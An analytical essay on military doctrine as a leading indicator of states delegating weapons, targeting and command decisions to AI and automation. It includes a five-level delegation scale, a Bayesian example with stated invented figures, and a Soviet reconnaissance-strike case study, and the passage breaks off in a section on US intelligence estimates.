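# Military doctrine as a predictor of how far states delegate decisions to AI

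## What doctrine is, what delegation is, and how one might forecast the other

Military doctrine is the set of principles that a state's armed forces officially adopt and teach about how to fight. It ranges from how an army intends to win a campaign to the steps for requesting a medical helicopter. Many armed forces publish at least part of their doctrine, and foreign analysts read it to guess what those forces will buy, how they will train and what they will do in a war.

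Armed forces use software to sort intelligence, propose targets, steer weapons and, in some cases, choose what those weapons hit. When software makes a choice that a soldier or commander would otherwise make, the state has delegated that choice. Several governments have written at length about how much they intend to delegate, and their writing may be a decent forecast of what they will do. That depends on which texts the analyst picks, how closely armies follow their own doctrine, and whether states that write boldly about these systems field them more often than states that don't.

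### Which texts count as doctrine

People use the word "doctrine" for almost anything a military writes, and these texts differ greatly in how binding they are.

Binding directives rank highest. In the United States these are, strictly speaking, policy rather than doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, classify a matter as policy if it can only be addressed with words like "shall" and "must". Policy can assign tasks and create requirements for equipment that nobody has yet. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, is one such policy.

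Field manuals come next and are doctrine in the narrow sense. The U.S. Army's *Doctrine Primer* (2019) defines doctrine as fundamental principles, with supporting tactics, techniques, procedures, terms and symbols, and describes it as "authoritative" while leaving room for judgment. The Army ranks publications of broad principle above field manuals, and field manuals above booklets of technique. When two publications conflict, a soldier follows the higher-ranking one.

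Staff-college textbooks rank lower. Officers learn from them and they carry an institution's name, but no one has to follow them. In journals, officers argue with one another, and a bold article may represent a faction's view, an attempt to test reactions, or one colonel's opinion. Speeches rank last because they take little effort and bind no one, though a head of state's speech can later become a directive. This ranking is by authority rather than usefulness. Where a military keeps its manuals secret, textbooks and journals may be all that outsiders can get.

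More authoritative doctrine also tends to be less forward-looking. The U.S. Army separates doctrine, which covers forces as they are now equipped and trained, from "concepts", which are proposals for fighting differently some 5 to 15 years ahead. Units in operations use doctrine, while concepts are for experimentation. The *Primer* states that "Doctrine changes when practice changes." If that were always so, the most authoritative manuals would be nearly useless for forecasting, because they would describe what analysts could already observe. The Army has revised its main operations manual 22 times since 1905, about once every five years on average, but it kept one edition from 1923 to 1939, while tanks and aircraft changed drastically. After a revision, a major change takes up to five years to spread through the force.

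A famous exception is the 1986 edition of that same manual, which set out the US Army's approach to fighting called AirLand Battle. *Lessons from the Past*, published by the Association of the United States Army, includes the judgment that the manual was "a vision of what was possible rather than an owner's manual". Some of its ideas were so far ahead of the Army's equipment that many officers balked at them. A manual can therefore be ahead of practice, but an analyst can't assume that any given one is.

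### Whether armies do what they write

The political scientist Barry Posen explains doctrine as a response to uncertainty. Armies exist for war but spend most of their time at peace, so they get very little realistic practice. In war, friction makes it hard to get anything done, fog makes it hard to find out what is happening, people are afraid, and the enemy is trying to make all of this worse. An army can't remove that uncertainty, but it can write down an agreed way of fighting and drill it, so that its people share a starting point when war begins. On this account, doctrine should shape conduct a good deal, because much of its purpose is to hold the force together under stress.

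Posen gives doctrine other purposes too, which make it harder for a foreign reader to interpret. Governments use it to deter adversaries and reassure allies. Generals use it to justify their budgets to society and to show politicians that they have already considered civilian wishes, which helps keep politicians out of operations. It also presents recruits with an appealing picture of military life. The writers balance these purposes according to the politics of the time. Posen mentions the postwar German army, whose principles included the idea that soldiers keep their own consciences when they put on a uniform. A reader who finds a passage promising human control over weapons, or boasting that a state's machines will outfight the enemy's, should ask which audience it was written for.

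Paul Johnston was more skeptical. His article "Doctrine Is Not Enough", published in the US Army War College quarterly *Parameters* in 2000, argues that written doctrine has only a minor or indirect effect on how armies behave. In his view, people change their minds through emotional experience, so wars teach armies things that peacetime manuals can't. What carries over between wars is corporate culture, the beliefs and habits that officers pick up from one another. *What we disagree about when we disagree about doctrine* (2023), a study of how staff officers use doctrine, recounts Johnston's example of the British Army between the world wars, which had formal doctrine for combining tanks with infantry but was slow to combine them.

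Most of the evidence supports Johnston's view. *Doctrine of eternal recurrence* (Long, 2008) compared what the US military wrote about fighting insurgents with what it did in the 1960s and in 2003–2006, and rejected the assumption that the two are tightly linked. Ingrained beliefs within the organisation influenced operations much more than the manuals did. For the 2023 study, a serving officer followed the headquarters of a multinational NATO division through a year of training, interviewed 33 commanders and senior staff, and never saw a staff officer there consult written doctrine. Daily work followed standard operating procedures, and officers understood the same NATO manuals differently.

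In that last case, the division was exercising, not fighting, and the same officers were keen to discuss doctrinal principles at a whiteboard, so the author concludes that they carry doctrine in their heads, through experience. Not opening the book is weak evidence that the book had no influence, but it does suggest that the influence is filtered through much personal and national interpretation. Even Posen gives an example that Johnston could have used. In the late 1970s General William DePuy rewrote US Army doctrine around killing Soviet armour efficiently with tanks and anti-tank missiles, a reasonable answer to the problem at hand. The new doctrine met heavy resistance, partly because it did not "feel" right to officers who believed in manoeuvre.

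*First War Syndrome* (Long, 2010), a later study of American and British forces in Kenya, South Vietnam and Iraq, qualifies this. It found that organisational culture strongly influences doctrine and operations when information from the battlefield is ambiguous, and much less when it is clear. Counterinsurgency is among the most ambiguous kinds of war. By contrast, a unit that keeps losing drones because the enemy jams their radio links has clear information, and one might expect it to change its methods whatever its culture or manuals recommend.

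There is another reason not to apply these findings directly to machines. Long's cases concern how people patrol, raid and deal with villagers, and a sergeant can depart from the manual in any of these. Delegation depends partly on engineering. A unit's culture cannot make a weapon pick its own targets if the weapon lacks the software to do so, and someone has to write a requirement and sign a contract before it gets that software. Doctrinal texts may therefore constrain procurement more than conduct, but this is a guess that the historical cases have to test.

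Doctrine can help forecast what a military will do without causing it, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm. In *The Nature of Military Doctrine*, published by The Strategy Bridge, Aaron Jackson, who spent almost seven years developing doctrine for the Australian armed forces, calls doctrine a "tangible representation" of a military's beliefs and holds that the beliefs matter much more than the manual. If he is right, a manual that nobody reads could still predict what an army will do, so long as it fairly describes what the army believes. Johnston's argument that written doctrine has little effect is compatible with this. Long's finding is a bigger problem for forecasting, because it suggests that the beliefs in the manual often differ from those in the organisation.

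Jackson would also count unwritten things as doctrine, including a military's purchasing preferences. That definition is too broad for forecasting, because if purchases count as doctrine, using doctrine to predict them is circular. The predictor therefore has to be a dated text.

### Five levels of delegation and four kinds of decision

A forecast of military delegation to AI needs to specify which decision is involved and how much of it the machine handles, because "handing war over to AI" is too vague to predict.

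A scale already exists for the first of these. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts research on how people supervise machines into five levels of control over weapons. The scale below follows Sharkey's closely, with two differences. It begins with a machine that supplies information (Sharkey's first level mentions no program at all), and it also covers decisions other than firing.

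1. **The machine informs.** MetaConstellation, a platform from the American company Palantir, merges data from satellites, radars and other sensors, and its image-recognition models detect and track vehicles. An analyst who uses it only to see where the vehicles are still decides alone what to do about them.
2. **The machine recommends.** A program draws up a list of possible targets and an officer picks one, or none.
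3. **The machine acts once a human approves.** Software chooses a target for a missile already in flight, and the missile turns towards it only after an operator presses "accept".
4. **The machine acts unless a human stops it.** An air-defence battery tracks an incoming object, classifies it as hostile and will fire when the countdown ends, unless the crew vetoes the launch.
5. **The machine acts alone after someone has switched it on.** Israel Aerospace Industries calls its Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area until it detects a radar and then dives on it, a "fire and forget" autonomous weapon.

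A system at the fifth level for choosing and attacking targets is an autonomous weapon. Software at the first two levels, which sorts information or proposes targets and plans for people to decide on, is a decision-support system. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, note that militaries have had decision-support systems since the 1970s, first built on hand-made decision trees and more recently on machine learning.

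The steps between levels are uneven. Sharkey regards the third level as unacceptable because people who approve a computer's choices tend to stop checking them, which psychologists call automation bias. The evidence includes an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at the approval level became significantly less accurate. Sharkey's warning about the fourth level is the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war in 2003, killing three airmen. Even for a forecaster who doesn't share Sharkey's verdicts, the practical point is that an army at level 3 on paper can operate much nearer level 4 when it is busy.

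Wording also blurs the levels. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) slightly modified Sharkey's ladder. At level 4 of their version, a supervising human can override the machine and abort the attack, while in Sharkey's version the human has "restricted time to veto". These descriptions could fit the same weapon, or two different weapons, one that gives its operator ten minutes to intervene and one that gives four seconds. Official texts often use phrases like "human supervision" that fit either description, and some of these phrases would also fit level 3.

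Delegation also varies by the kind of decision. Attack is striking a particular target. Targeting is choosing what to strike. Command is planning and ordering operations, such as which brigade moves where and when. Nuclear release is the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state can delegate at quite different levels across the four. A navy might let a ship's guns fire on incoming missiles unless the crew intervenes (attack, level 4), have software suggest targets ashore (targeting, level 2), plan its campaigns with nothing more than a digital map (command, level 1), and keep software away from nuclear release entirely. Both "relies on AI" and "keeps humans in control" would be true of this navy, but neither description specifies which decisions it delegates or how far.

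### Automation, autonomy and AI

Doctrine writers often run these three words together, and each of them means something different.

Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which take in an unstructured environment, work out alternatives and choose among them under uncertainty. Many machines combine the two. The US Air Force's Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, is highly automated and shows a low level of autonomy only when it loses its link to its operators and lands itself at an emergency airfield.

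Lawyers and diplomats who argue about weapons apply a different test, which doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is. According to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law, the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross agree in substance that an autonomous weapon must be able to select and engage targets without human intervention.

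AI is a family of techniques. Wood and colleagues use Luciano Floridi's definition, under which an AI system pursues objectives set by people, produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, learns from data and can improve its own behaviour. Such a system may sit on any rung of the ladder. A person who uses MetaConstellation as a map has delegated almost nothing, even though it contains a lot of AI. A landmine contains no AI, but it follows one rule and explodes with no human decision at that moment. Wood and colleagues recommend naming the system and its task instead of saying "AI" wherever possible. The same approach is useful for reading doctrine, because a manual can mention AI often while implying only level 1.

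If level 5 is read broadly enough to include the landmine and the Harpy, many states reached it long ago. Forecasting whether a state will field a weapon that acts alone is therefore useful only if the question is narrower, for example limited to weapons that hunt for vehicles or people over a wide area.

### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a sign that appears before an outcome, and appears more often when the outcome is coming than when it isn't. Building permits, for example, are a leading indicator of house construction. Doctrine has to meet three conditions to be a leading indicator of delegation.

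Doctrine can predict delegation only if it comes first, and both dates are hard to establish. A weapon has a first prototype, a first test, a first unit and a first use in combat, but the sensible fielding date is when ordinary units have it for operations. Secrecy can also reverse the apparent order. If a military fields a system in secret, publishes a manual two years later and unveils the system the year after that, the manual will seem to have predicted a system that was already fielded.

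To predict delegation, doctrine must differ between states that delegate and states that don't. If every state that fielded autonomous weapons had first praised them in print, that would be good evidence only if the states that never fielded them had mostly not done so. Retrospective accounts can't show this, because they usually start from a weapon and trace it back to a far-sighted text, which leaves out the texts that no weapon followed.

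Outsiders must also be able to read the doctrine. Posen thinks doctrine is hard to hide, and that is true of the general way an army means to fight, since the army has to teach it to so many people, but much less true of details. During the Cold War the US Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, kept even American civilian officials away from the nuclear war plan, so a foreign analyst should expect to find little in open print about the rules for nuclear release. Analysts also need to tell what level of delegation the words describe, and "human supervision" is too vague for that. The delegation itself can be just as hard to see, since an air-defence battery looks the same from outside whether its software waits for a human's approval or acts unless a human vetoes it.

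### A worked example, with invented numbers

How much a piece of doctrine should move a forecast comes down to arithmetic. None of the figures that follow describe the real world.

Say that before anyone reads a state's doctrine, the chance that it will field level 5 weapons within five years is 30%. Say too that among states that will field them, 80% endorse such weapons in their doctrine beforehand, and that among states that won't, 50% endorse them anyway. Out of 100 such states, the numbers fall like this:

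| | Endorse in doctrine | Do not endorse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will field level 5 weapons | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Will not | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Total | 59 | 41 | 100 |

If an analyst finds the endorsement in a state's manual, that state is one of 59, of which 24 will field the weapons, so the chance is 24/59, or about 41%. The likelihood ratio gives the same result. It is how often the endorsement appears in states that will field the weapons divided by how often it appears in states that won't, or 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 0.30/0.70 × 1.6 ≈ 0.69, which convert to a probability of 0.69/1.69 ≈ 0.41.

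A rise from 30% to 41% is useful, but it is much smaller than most people would expect after reading a general staff's confident chapter on robotic warfare. The lack of an endorsement changes the estimate more in this example, because only 6 of the 41 states without one go on to field the weapons, which lowers the chance from 30% to about 15%.

The value of doctrine as evidence depends on how much the two rates differ. If both groups endorse the weapons 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the chance that a state will field them stays at 30%, however detailed or bellicose the text is. If the states that won't field the weapons endorse them only 10% of the time, while the others still do so 80% of the time, the ratio is 8 and the chance rises to about 77%. Posen's list of audiences explains why the real ratio might be low. A state that wants to frighten an adversary may endorse weapons it can't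 build, which raises the rate of false alarms. A state that wants to reassure its public may avoid endorsing weapons it is already buying, which raises the rate of missed cases.

An analyst can easily count the same evidence twice. If a minister's speech merely repeats the manual, it adds no new evidence, and multiplying the odds by 1.6 again would wrongly raise the forecast to 52%. The starting estimate of 30% can cause the same problem. It might be based on the state's enemies and budget, or on adoption-capacity theory, which predicts who will take up a military innovation from its cost and the organisational change it demands. If the state's doctrine simply reflects the same enemies and budget, the analyst has already counted most of the information in the manual, and the remaining ratio is closer to 1 than it first appeared.

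### The case record

Nobody has a table of 100 states with real numbers in it. There are a handful of militaries whose texts and weapons historians can date, and to compare them one needs the same facts about each. Every case therefore closes with a case record of five items:

- the date of the text;
- the level of delegation it implied, and for which kind of decision;
- the date and level of what the state fielded;
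- a verdict;
- the best rival explanation.

The verdict takes one of five values. A *hit* means the text came first and the forces reached roughly the level it described in roughly the time its writers expected. *Early* means the text was right about the direction, but fielding took far longer than they expected. *Late* means the text described what units already had. A *miss* means the text came first, but the forces moved in a different direction or did not change. *No prior text* means doctrine contained no position on the machines when they arrived.

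Considering a rival explanation guards against reading too much into a correct forecast. A threat from a stronger neighbour may lead a state both to write about autonomous weapons and to buy them. An analyst who looked only at the threat would then have made the same forecast without reading the state's doctrine.

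## The Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex, 1968–1991

Soviet officers wrote a great deal about automating war, much of it for one another. In the 1960s the Ministry of Defence printed a secret edition of its journal *Military Thought* three times a year for division commanders and more senior officers. The CIA obtained copies, translated many of the articles and released them decades later. Officers writing in secret were not trying to frighten an adversary or calm the public. Two of the motives that Posen warns about therefore mostly do not apply, though competition for budgets still does.

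These articles are mostly about computers for headquarters. The reconnaissance-strike complex, the idea that made Soviet theorists famous among Western analysts, came more than ten years later and depended on the same kind of computers working.

### Which decisions the machines were to get

Marshal Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff for most of the 1960s, argued in a 1963 article that weapons had advanced greatly since 1945 but troop control, the Soviet term for the command and control of forces, had advanced only slightly. The article is available in English as the CIA's *Raising Troop Control to the Level of Modern Requirements* (1975). In one exercise, the commander of a front (a group of several armies) took about nine hours to decide to move his troops forward. In others, the staff's information was three to four hours out of date, long enough for troops on the march to cover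 100 kilometres or more. The control equipment was scarce, slow, bulky and easy to jam.

Zakharov wanted mobile computers that took in coded reports directly, collated the data and "automatically find the optimal variant for the decision". They could carry out every stage of planning. The commander would still decide personally, after at most a short exchange with a few subordinates, because a nuclear war would leave no time for conferences. That is level 2 for command on the five-level scale. Zakharov hoped to do without staff officers, of whom a front headquarters had 1,300 on its rolls.

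In September 1968, Major General Anureyev and Colonel Khabarov distinguished automatic from automated systems in a lecture to students at the General Staff Academy. The lecture survives as the CIA's *Principles of the Automation and Mechanization of Troop Control* (1976). In an *automatic* system, people only monitor. Anureyev and Khabarov allowed such systems only for weapons and combat equipment, for example to guide missiles and interceptor aircraft to their targets or to keep up a set rate of fire. For large formations they wanted *automated* systems, in which the commander remains the main factor and the computer gives him more room to analyse and decide, but they wrote that it does not replace him at any stage.

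Their reason was practical. A machine can steer a missile because speed, altitude and coordinates are numbers, but the interactions among the many parts of an army's staff are very hard to reduce to rules. Mathematics could still help a commander predict the result of a plan, calculate how many forces a given result needs, and choose the best plan for the forces at hand. But his decision was "always something more than the simple total of calculations".

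Anureyev and Khabarov also gave the case for speed a formula:

T_con + T_act ≤ T_crit

T_con is the time a headquarters spends collecting information, deciding and sending out orders. T_act is the time the forces need to carry the order out. T_crit is the moment after which the order is useless because the information behind it has gone stale. The time left for the headquarters is therefore T_crit minus T_act. They worked this out for a nuclear retaliation, with newer Soviet missiles that took 3 minutes to launch and older ones that took 20:

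| Minutes left for the control cycle | Against Polaris A-3 | Against Minuteman |
|---|---|---|
| Newer missiles, radar warning | 12 | 14 |
| Newer missiles, warning from space | 17 | 30 |
| Older missiles, radar warning | −5 | −3 |
| Older missiles, warning from space | 0 | 13 |

The Minuteman column implies 17 minutes of radar warning, which leaves 14 minutes for a missile that needs 3 and makes a launch impossible for one that needs 20. Numbers like these are a standard argument for letting a machine decide. The lecturers drew a tamer conclusion, that warning from space was worth a great deal and that staffs should calculate faster. They suggested linear programming, a method for dividing up limited resources, to share out warheads among targets. That is level 2 for targeting, and it leaves nuclear release with people. (Perimeter, a system meant to launch a retaliation after a strike had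 killed the leadership, came later.)

Machines had the most autonomy in air defence, where the lecture described systems already in use. Individual anti-aircraft missile systems contained a fully automated system, and whole air-defence units had automated control. If people only monitored these systems, the delegation was near level 4 for attack, although letting a machine steer a missile to a target an officer has picked delegates less than letting it pick the target.

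### The quarrel over cost and time

Early in 1968 Lieutenant General P. Kurochkin of the communications troops proposed that the army mount civilian Minsk-22 computers on vehicles and connect them over existing lines. Only fronts and armies would get the computers. He argued that a purpose-built system linking every level of command would cost too much and take too long. His evidence came from the Leningrad Military District, where computers solved staff problems 3.1 times faster than officers working by hand.

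Five colonels answered Kurochkin in the same journal later that year. Their replies are translated in *Speeding Up the Automation of Control Processes in Ground Forces Formations* (Kolgushkin, Chernyshev and colleagues, 1976). Most of the colonels thought Kurochkin had chosen the wrong tasks to automate, because his computers would speed up calculations but people would still gather, code and enter the reports. Chernyshev noted that enemy nuclear artillery stayed in one position for about five minutes and a Lance missile for 20 to 25, while a front headquarters took four to five hours to assemble a full situation report. His modelling showed that automating only the calculations would shorten the whole cycle by 16 percent. Kolgushkin called for a 20- to 30-fold speed-up, with data reaching staffs two to five minutes after an event.

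Communications were another obstacle. Existing radio links garbled at least one character in every 100, according to Malenko, and an automated system could tolerate no more than one in 10,000. Sagaydak blamed management. Over ten years the ground forces had spent, without coordination, enough money to pay for a substantial part of a proper system, and some of the equipment they had bought did not fit together.

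The fifth colonel, named Khabarov and probably the co-author of the Academy lecture, mostly took Kurochkin's side. He argued that the cheap machines were already available and that officers could learn on them. The defence minister had already chosen this course, ordering military districts in September 1967 to set up computer centres with the Minsk-22 by 1970.

Zakharov returned to the subject in 1970, in an article that the CIA translated as *The Status of Electronic Computer Equipment and Ways to Increase the Effectiveness* (1975). He divided computerization into three stages. First, headquarters would install separate computers and calculators for separate problems, with officers still preparing the data by hand. Next, groups of computers in self-contained automated sectors would receive data over communications lines and store it for several uses. Finally, one integrated system would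 cover many levels of command. The General Staff and some other central bodies were still finishing the first stage. He placed the last stage in "the coming years".

He acknowledged that procedures took too long to develop, that some problems were out of date before the programmers had finished them, and that the quality of computer work lagged behind what headquarters needed. He also repeated that computers do not replace the creative work of commanders. So the Soviet position on command barely moved from level 2 between 1963 and 1970, and the argument was about whether the army could manage even that.

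### From finding a target to hitting it

A reconnaissance-strike complex joins sensors, precision weapons and automated command so that forces can hit a target soon after they find it. Vego (1990), in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice*, a study for the US Army's Soviet Army Studies Office, explains the problem it was meant to solve. Forces used to reconnoitre a target twice, once before planning an attack and again just before striking. Tanks could move in between. The complex was to remove the need for the second look, in roughly this order:

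1. Reconnaissance aircraft, or other sources such as special forces behind enemy lines, detect and locate the target.
2. A mobile control centre on the ground receives the data, and its computers evaluate the target.
3. The computers help match the target to the most suitable available weapon, using target programs prepared in advance.
4. The system works out the firing data. For this it must know its own position precisely, so Soviet definitions list a means of fixing that position as a component in its own right.
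5. Aircraft or missiles strike, and the system guides them where the weapon allows it.

The whole cycle was to take no more than 6 to 10 minutes, and in good conditions artillery shells could land two minutes after someone recognised the target. The colonels of 1968 had asked for roughly these times.

The smaller version, the reconnaissance-fire complex, used guns and rocket artillery. A division would run one against targets up to about 50 kilometres away. The full reconnaissance-strike complex used tactical aircraft and ground-launched missiles and reached 200 to 300 kilometres, or up to 500 in some accounts. Commanders would assemble either type from whatever sensors and weapons the task needed instead of keeping it as a permanent unit, and a single radar or battery could belong to two complexes at once.

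The Soviet military dictionary of 1986 defined the complex as a "unified automated system". In the vocabulary of the 1968 lecture, "automated" meant that a human remained in the loop as the main factor. Vego likewise describes the computer's output as a basis for decision-making. These descriptions suggest level 2 or 3 for targeting. But they leave open who approves the shot, and a cycle of a few minutes could lead a busy headquarters to approve the computer's proposals with little scrutiny.

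### Ogarkov's revolution

The complex was part of a larger theory whose best-known advocate was Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977. *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, Dima Adamsky's historical study of ideas that the Soviet military developed but never carried out, gives the fullest account of the theory among the sources used here. Soviet theorists counted two earlier revolutions in the century, the first brought by engines, which led to deep armoured operations and strategic bombing, and the second by nuclear weapons and missiles in the 1950s. By the mid-1970s they believed that a third had begun, driven by microelectronics, lasers, better sensors and guided weapons.

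Ogarkov argued that armies could now see and strike deep behind the front, and that this break with the past required more than small adjustments to old methods. If both sides could hit moving forces hundreds of kilometres away, a defender no longer had to wait for the attack to arrive, so the difference between offence and defence began to blur. Soviet theorists expected both sides to acquire the new weapons at about the same rate, so the advantage would go to whoever reorganised first.

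Nuclear stalemate made the argument more urgent. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) shows that in his publications from 1977 to 1985, Ogarkov grew increasingly insistent that neither side could win a nuclear exchange by striking first. He also dismissed limited nuclear war as fantasy, which left a long conventional war as the kind to prepare for.

In 1984 Ogarkov predicted that new weapons would raise the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude", or at least tenfold, and bring them close to weapons of mass destruction. *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, published by the Washington defence think tank CSBA, reproduces the passage. His prediction concerns destructive power, and a force could have all of that power with a human approving every shot.

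Soviet theorists expected automation to shorten the time from planning to decision and from detection to destruction, and to strengthen control from the centre. Vego thought that senior Soviet commanders were already too reluctant to delegate to their subordinates. That reluctance might have extended to software, or it might have led commanders to prefer software because it does what their own staff programmed it to do.

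### The exercises, 1980–1984

General A. D. Danilevich, a close associate of Ogarkov's on the General Staff, drafted a five-volume classified guide to operations under the new conditions, and from 1980 Ogarkov tested it in war games and manoeuvres.

The exercises Iug-80 ("South") and Zapad-81 ("West") came first. Zapad-81 introduced the operational manoeuvre group, an armoured force that would slip deep into NATO's rear early in a war and fight there with long-range fire support. In Soyuz-83, troops practised using the group on a larger scale. Zapad-83 was the main trial of the reconnaissance-strike complexes. Both sides in its scenario had precision weapons, and the troops practised defending against them, attacking the enemy's complexes and commanding their own. Zapad-84 was a variation on the same theme.

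General V. I. Varennikov, chief of the General Staff's operations directorate, concluded that the 1984 manoeuvres had confirmed the basic Soviet assumptions about future war. Danilevich had drafted the guide as a deputy in the same directorate, so Varennikov was partly assessing his own department's work. An exercise can also rehearse the command of a weapon that few units possess, so the manoeuvres show that the General Staff took the idea seriously, but not that ordinary units had the equipment.

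### Why little reached the troops

In June 1990, Vego reported that Soviet forces had modern strike aircraft, self-propelled guns, and SS-21 missiles far more accurate than the Scuds and Frogs they were replacing. But they lacked reliable computers and networks to connect them. Soviet manufacturers guaranteed their minicomputers for only 200 hours of error-free operation, while the world standard was 20,000 to 40,000. Different computer systems reportedly had no links with one another, and there were hardly any broad networks. Vego concluded that the theory exceeded the Soviet ability to apply it.

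The navy was a partial exception. Vego says it was the first Soviet service to build what amounted to reconnaissance-strike complexes, by combining submarines, bombers and missile ships against American carrier groups. An aircraft carrier on the open ocean is easier to find and tell apart from its surroundings than a tank column in Germany.

Politics made the shortage worse. Ogarkov had quarrelled with Defence Minister Dmitry Ustinov over the invasion of Afghanistan, procurement and the Soviet presence in the Third World. In September 1984 the leadership removed him as chief of the General Staff and sent him to Poland to command the Western theatre. He kept promoting his ideas there, with much less influence, until he lost that post too in 1988. Adamsky argues that the theory lacked bureaucratic support because it had become associated with an unpopular man.

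FitzGerald had looked for evidence that a dispute over new technology led to Ogarkov's removal and found none. Ustinov, Admiral Gorshkov and Ogarkov's successor, Sergei Akhromeyev, had all published similar views about the need for new weapons. The two accounts are broadly consistent if the men agreed on the technology but disagreed over money, authority and Afghanistan. However, she relied on what Soviet leaders chose to publish, which might not have revealed a fight over budgets. Either way, the idea had other powerful supporters, and Ogarkov repeated it in a book in April 1985. His removal probably slowed the programme more than it reduced support for it.

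The economy seems to have been the larger constraint. Ogarkov admitted in the mid-1980s that there were too few of the new weapons to begin a new stage in building the armed forces. In 1968, long before Ogarkov ran the General Staff, Sagaydak and Malenko complained of unreliable links and machines that could not exchange data. Vego made the same complaints in 1990, after Ogarkov had left. Until the mid-1980s the leadership could still have ordered industry to change direction, but the bureaucracy did not want this.

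Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, known as perestroika, then denied the General Staff the bigger budget and renewed military control over industrial priorities it had wanted. From 1985 civilian experts pressed instead for "defensive sufficiency", forces large enough to defend the country and no larger. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also required the Soviet Union to eliminate the SS-23, a missile intended to replace the Scud.

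Afghanistan was the one war in which Soviet forces could have tried out these ideas, but they mostly failed to, apart from some small, local operations that linked reconnaissance to fire. Adamsky offers several reasons: the theory was meant for large conventional battles but the army was fighting guerrillas, Ogarkov had opposed the war, and the complexes had their first mass exercise only in 1983, when the war was nearing its end. The timing is a weak explanation, because Soviet troops stayed until February 1989. The mismatch between theory and enemy is more convincing, as is the lack of equipment. The war did very little to advance the doctrine, and it gave foreign observers good reason to think the theory was far ahead of the army.

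### A "foreign term"

When Soviet journals began to discuss the definition of the reconnaissance-strike complex at length in 1983, they attributed the concept to the US military, and the Soviet military dictionary labelled it a foreign term. American specialists who studied the same literature called it a purely Soviet innovation with no Western equivalent. Adamsky, who notes this discrepancy, thinks Soviet analysts gave the Pentagon too much credit. They had watched Assault Breaker, an American test programme for striking tanks far behind the front, and saw a complete and revolutionary system in what the Americans regarded as a useful set of weapons. The Americans later studied the Soviet theory closely and borrowed from it.

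The confusion has lasted. CSBA credits the Soviets with introducing the term "reconnaissance-strike complex", but its example of a sensor in such a complex, the Pave Mover radar, was American.

By Adamsky's account, the Soviets began discussing a third revolution in the mid-1970s, before NATO had settled on its own plans for deep strikes, such as the US Army's AirLand Battle. This suggests that they were not merely copying. American weapons later provided concrete examples of the Soviet theory.

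Soviet writing about American weapons is hard to read as a statement of Soviet intent. A Soviet colonel who wrote that the Americans were building a machine to find and destroy tanks in minutes might have been warning his own army about a threat, arguing that the Soviet Union should build the same thing, or describing a secret Soviet project under a foreign name, since Soviet authors did not discuss their own systems openly. FitzGerald held that Soviet writers often used American doctrine as a foil for their own, present or planned. Vego conceded that they never referred directly to Soviet reconnaissance-strike complexes, but still had "little doubt" that these existed.

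That method of reading can be right, but a reader using it can easily mistake a description of one army for the plans of another. Vego's requirement that a complex reach 200 to 300 kilometres comes from an East German article whose title translates as "Automated NATO reconnaissance and fire complexes". His figures for how far each formation should look and strike (15 kilometres for a brigade, 70 for a division, 150 for a corps) come from a Soviet article on the "air-land operation" in a journal about foreign armies. Soviet forces were organised mainly in regiments, divisions and armies, so these figures look very much like American plans that a Soviet author summarised and an American analyst then mistook for Soviet ones.

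A Soviet article about American reconnaissance-strike complexes was about as likely to appear if Moscow was only worried about them as if it was building its own, so it should barely change a forecast. The Zapad exercises were better evidence, because an army that merely fears foreign complexes has little reason to train staffs to command Soviet ones. An analyst who relied on the exercises would have been right about what the General Staff wanted but would have overestimated what the troops would get.

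### Case record

- Date of the text: 1963 to 1970 for automated troop control. For the reconnaissance-strike complex, 1979, when a first and somewhat obscure mention of the fire version appeared, to 1984, the year of Ogarkov's tenfold claim.
- Level it implied: level 2 for command throughout. Level 2 or 3 for targeting with the complexes. About level 4 for attack in air defence. For nuclear release, computers calculated and people decided.
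- Date and level of what the state fielded: air-defence units had their automated systems by 1968. Military districts began installing computers in the late 1960s, at levels 1 and 2 for command. Troops rehearsed the complexes in 1983 and 1984, but in 1990 the ground forces still had sensors and weapons without dependable links between them, which probably meant level 1 for most targeting.
- Verdict: early. The theorists were right about the direction, and the parts were arriving, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 before its army had put them together. Air defence taken alone would count as late, because the 1968 lecture described equipment that units already had.
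- Best rival explanation: the weakness of Soviet electronics. An analyst who had ignored doctrine and looked only at the reliability of Soviet computers would have forecast slow fielding, and would have come closer to the truth than one who read Ogarkov.

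## What American intelligence predicted from Soviet doctrine

American intelligence agencies read the same Soviet writing before the outcome was known, and they had to make forecasts from it. They did so mainly in National Intelligence Estimates, joint judgments that the Director of Central Intelligence issued on behalf of several agencies. The analysts also had satellite photographs, intercepted signals and agents' reports, so the estimates don't show what the analysts could have predicted from doctrine alone. But many of the forecasts specify dates, and the US government has since declassified a good number of the estimates.

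### The estimates of 1984 and 1989

The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Nonnuclear Threat to NATO Airbases in Central Europe*, completed in October 1984, devoted three short paragraphs to the reconnaissance-strike complex. It reported that the Soviets had been experimenting with one for several years, apparently to counter American long-range systems that fired precision munitions. It described the complex as an unlikely weapon against airfields, because the Soviets already knew where the airfields were, and gave no date for fielding it. This was a sound assessment a year after Zapad-83, the main trial of the complexes.

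The analysts wrote that the complex could operate as an "autonomous fire entity" against unexpected targets. They almost certainly meant that its commander could fire without waiting for a higher headquarters, not that a machine chose the targets.

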